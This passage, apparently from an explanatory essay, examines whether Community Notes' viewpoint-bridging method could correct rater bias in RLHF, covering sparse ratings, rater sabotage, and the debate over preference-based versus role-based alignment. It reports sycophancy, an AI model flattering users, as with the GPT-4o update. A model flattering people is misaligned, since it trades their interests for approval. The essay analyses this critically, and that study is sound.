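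### Where this method fails

Requiring agreement across viewpoints keeps many good notes from ever appearing. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu et al., 2025) reports that X (formerly Twitter) had published only 8.3% of submitted notes by January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. By then, most people who will see a post have already seen it.

Truong and colleagues also ran X's published code on simulated raters, in a setting where they knew which notes were truly helpful. When 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes, the code withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With realistic numbers of ratings, which covered less than 1% of the possible rater-note pairs, it withheld more than 40% in every condition they tried. The simulations differed in other ways too, but the results suggest that the intercepts are much less reliable when ratings are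 sparse.

The method is also open to sabotage. In the simulations, the program broke down completely when about 12% of raters always voted against helpful notes, even without coordinating. A filter removes raters who often disagree with the outcome, but by then there were enough saboteurs to change the outcome. Columbia Journalism Review describes a real attempt. The owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to vote against a note. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day, although the timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this.

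Rewarding agreement can change how people rate. In September 2022, Twitter began scoring contributors by how often their ratings matched a note's final status, and new contributors needed a minimum score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang et al., 2026) found that the share of raters with the minority viewpoint then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and how well viewpoints matched fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

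Raters may have started voting for the answer they expected to win, which would make their agreement worthless as evidence. But this was not a controlled experiment. The platform relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time, and Twitter changed owners that October.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings the model can predict well from their viewpoint and leniency, whether or not they agree with the majority. This reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. This weighting protects consistent dissenters, but it would also give a high weight to someone who consistently rewards flattery.

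Community Notes' model may not help with the seven raters who like flattery. If raters differ mainly in their taste for flattery, the model can give the seven a viewpoint of +1 and the other three a viewpoint of −1. Flattering and accurate answers then get the same intercept, which removes the majority's advantage without favoring accuracy. If politics divides raters more, and seven out of ten people in each political camp like flattery, the single viewpoint number will capture politics instead. Flattering answers will then get high intercepts because they appeal to people who usually disagree.

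Even the tie depends on where the program places zero on the viewpoint scale. Moving the seven to 0.6 and the three to −1.4 gives the same predictions if the intercepts change to compensate. With an overall average of 0.4, the flattering answer's intercept rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the accurate answer's falls from 0.1 to −0.1. Both versions fit the ratings equally well, so the penalties determine which one the program chooses.

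Using this method in RLHF would also require several raters per answer and a model that predicts a new answer's intercept from its text. The method is most promising for political questions, where raters' mistakes are likely to depend on their viewpoints, and least promising for questions where almost everyone makes the same mistake.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

These remedies require the developer to know which of the raters' preferences to correct. Researchers disagree about whether models should be trained to follow people's preferences or a standard that may override them.

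*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) argues that AI systems should be able to represent people with different values and perspectives. A system could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective that the user chooses, or match how often different views occur in a population. On this view, averaging away disagreement loses something valuable. Developers also have no obvious right to impose their taste on millions of people, especially on questions where reasonable people differ.

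Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target. They want AI systems to meet standards that suit their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that are negotiated by the people affected. Similarly, an accountant's job is to keep accurate books, even if the client would prefer to see higher profits.

The two positions can give different answers about the business plan. A system that matched the population's preferences would praise the plan 70% of the time, and one that users could steer would praise it for any user who asked it to. If the agreed role is an adviser, the system should mention the flaw to everyone, though it could still adapt its tone. But the first position doesn't always favour the majority, because a system that presents the range of reasonable answers would also have to mention the flaw. Someone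 would have to decide whether unqualified praise counts as reasonable.

When people negotiate a shared standard, someone must choose who takes part, and the participants may share a mistake just as raters do. They may also agree on a word such as "honest" but disagree about whether a particular answer is honest. Writing a standard down also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy.

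For many features, a developer can decide separately whether to follow a person's taste. Giving someone paragraphs because they prefer them to lists doesn't harm anyone else, but giving them the unsafe answers they prefer can hurt people who never rated anything. Flattery is harder to classify because the person who enjoys it is usually also the person it harms.
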